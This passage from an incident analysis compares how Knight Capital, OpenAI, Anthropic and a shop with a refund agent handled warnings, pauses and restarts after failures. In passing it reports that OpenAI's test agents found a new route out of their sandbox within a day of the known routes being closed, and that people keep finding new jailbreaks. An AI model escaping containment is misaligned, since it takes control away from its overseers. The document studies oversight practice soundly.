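At Knight and in both OpenAI cases, somebody inside the company had a relevant warning before most of the harm occurred. A rule for handling those warnings would have helped more than additional monitoring. Nobody at Knight was assigned to read the emails. OpenAI's testers had an opinion but couldn't block the release, and its on-call staff could recommend a stop but had no rule for when to do so.

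This comparison makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators knew how each case ended and searched the records for signs of it. Nobody has counted the other mornings on which Knight's systems sent similar emails, or the other updates that testers disliked and users then enjoyed without harm. If OpenAI had stopped every evaluation in which an agent did something odd, it might have had to stop a great many. The answer is probably to make pauses disrupt so little that staff can call one and be wrong without doing much damage. Pausing an internal evaluation for a day delays some research, whereas taking Fable 5 away from every customer for 19 days is a very expensive mistake if the danger turns out to be small.

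Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from users worldwide less than five hours after the government sent its directive. This was the fastest stop of a widely used AI model, and also the one with the most doubtful justification. Developers of hosted models can evidently stop them quickly when they have to. In the other cases, most of the delay came before anyone had decided to stop, which agrees with the calculation for the shop whose analyst reported the problem to one department after another.

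Written policy played a surprisingly small part in these cases. Knight had no incident procedure for its staff to follow. OpenAI had an incident response plan before July 2026, but the plan did not make clear enough who should decide about misbehaving agents, and the company is now adding this. The government stopped Fable 5 with a power that lawmakers had not designed for AI systems. The clearest exception came in August, when OpenAI applied a threshold from its published framework to Astra before the model reached customers. One success does not prove that written thresholds work, and OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful a few weeks after the intrusion. But the framework gave its staff a question they could answer, namely whether they could rule out the critical level.

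In each of these restarts, the people in charge had good evidence that the old fault would not recur in the same form, but much less evidence about similar faults. Knight corrected the one system that had used test data in 2011, then lost sixty times as much through another system ten months later. OpenAI closed the known routes out of its test environment in July, and its agents found another within about a day. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report, but Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. Before the shop restarts its refund agent, its staff should therefore spend a day trying to get undeserved refunds in new ways, instead of only repeating the wording that customers used last time.
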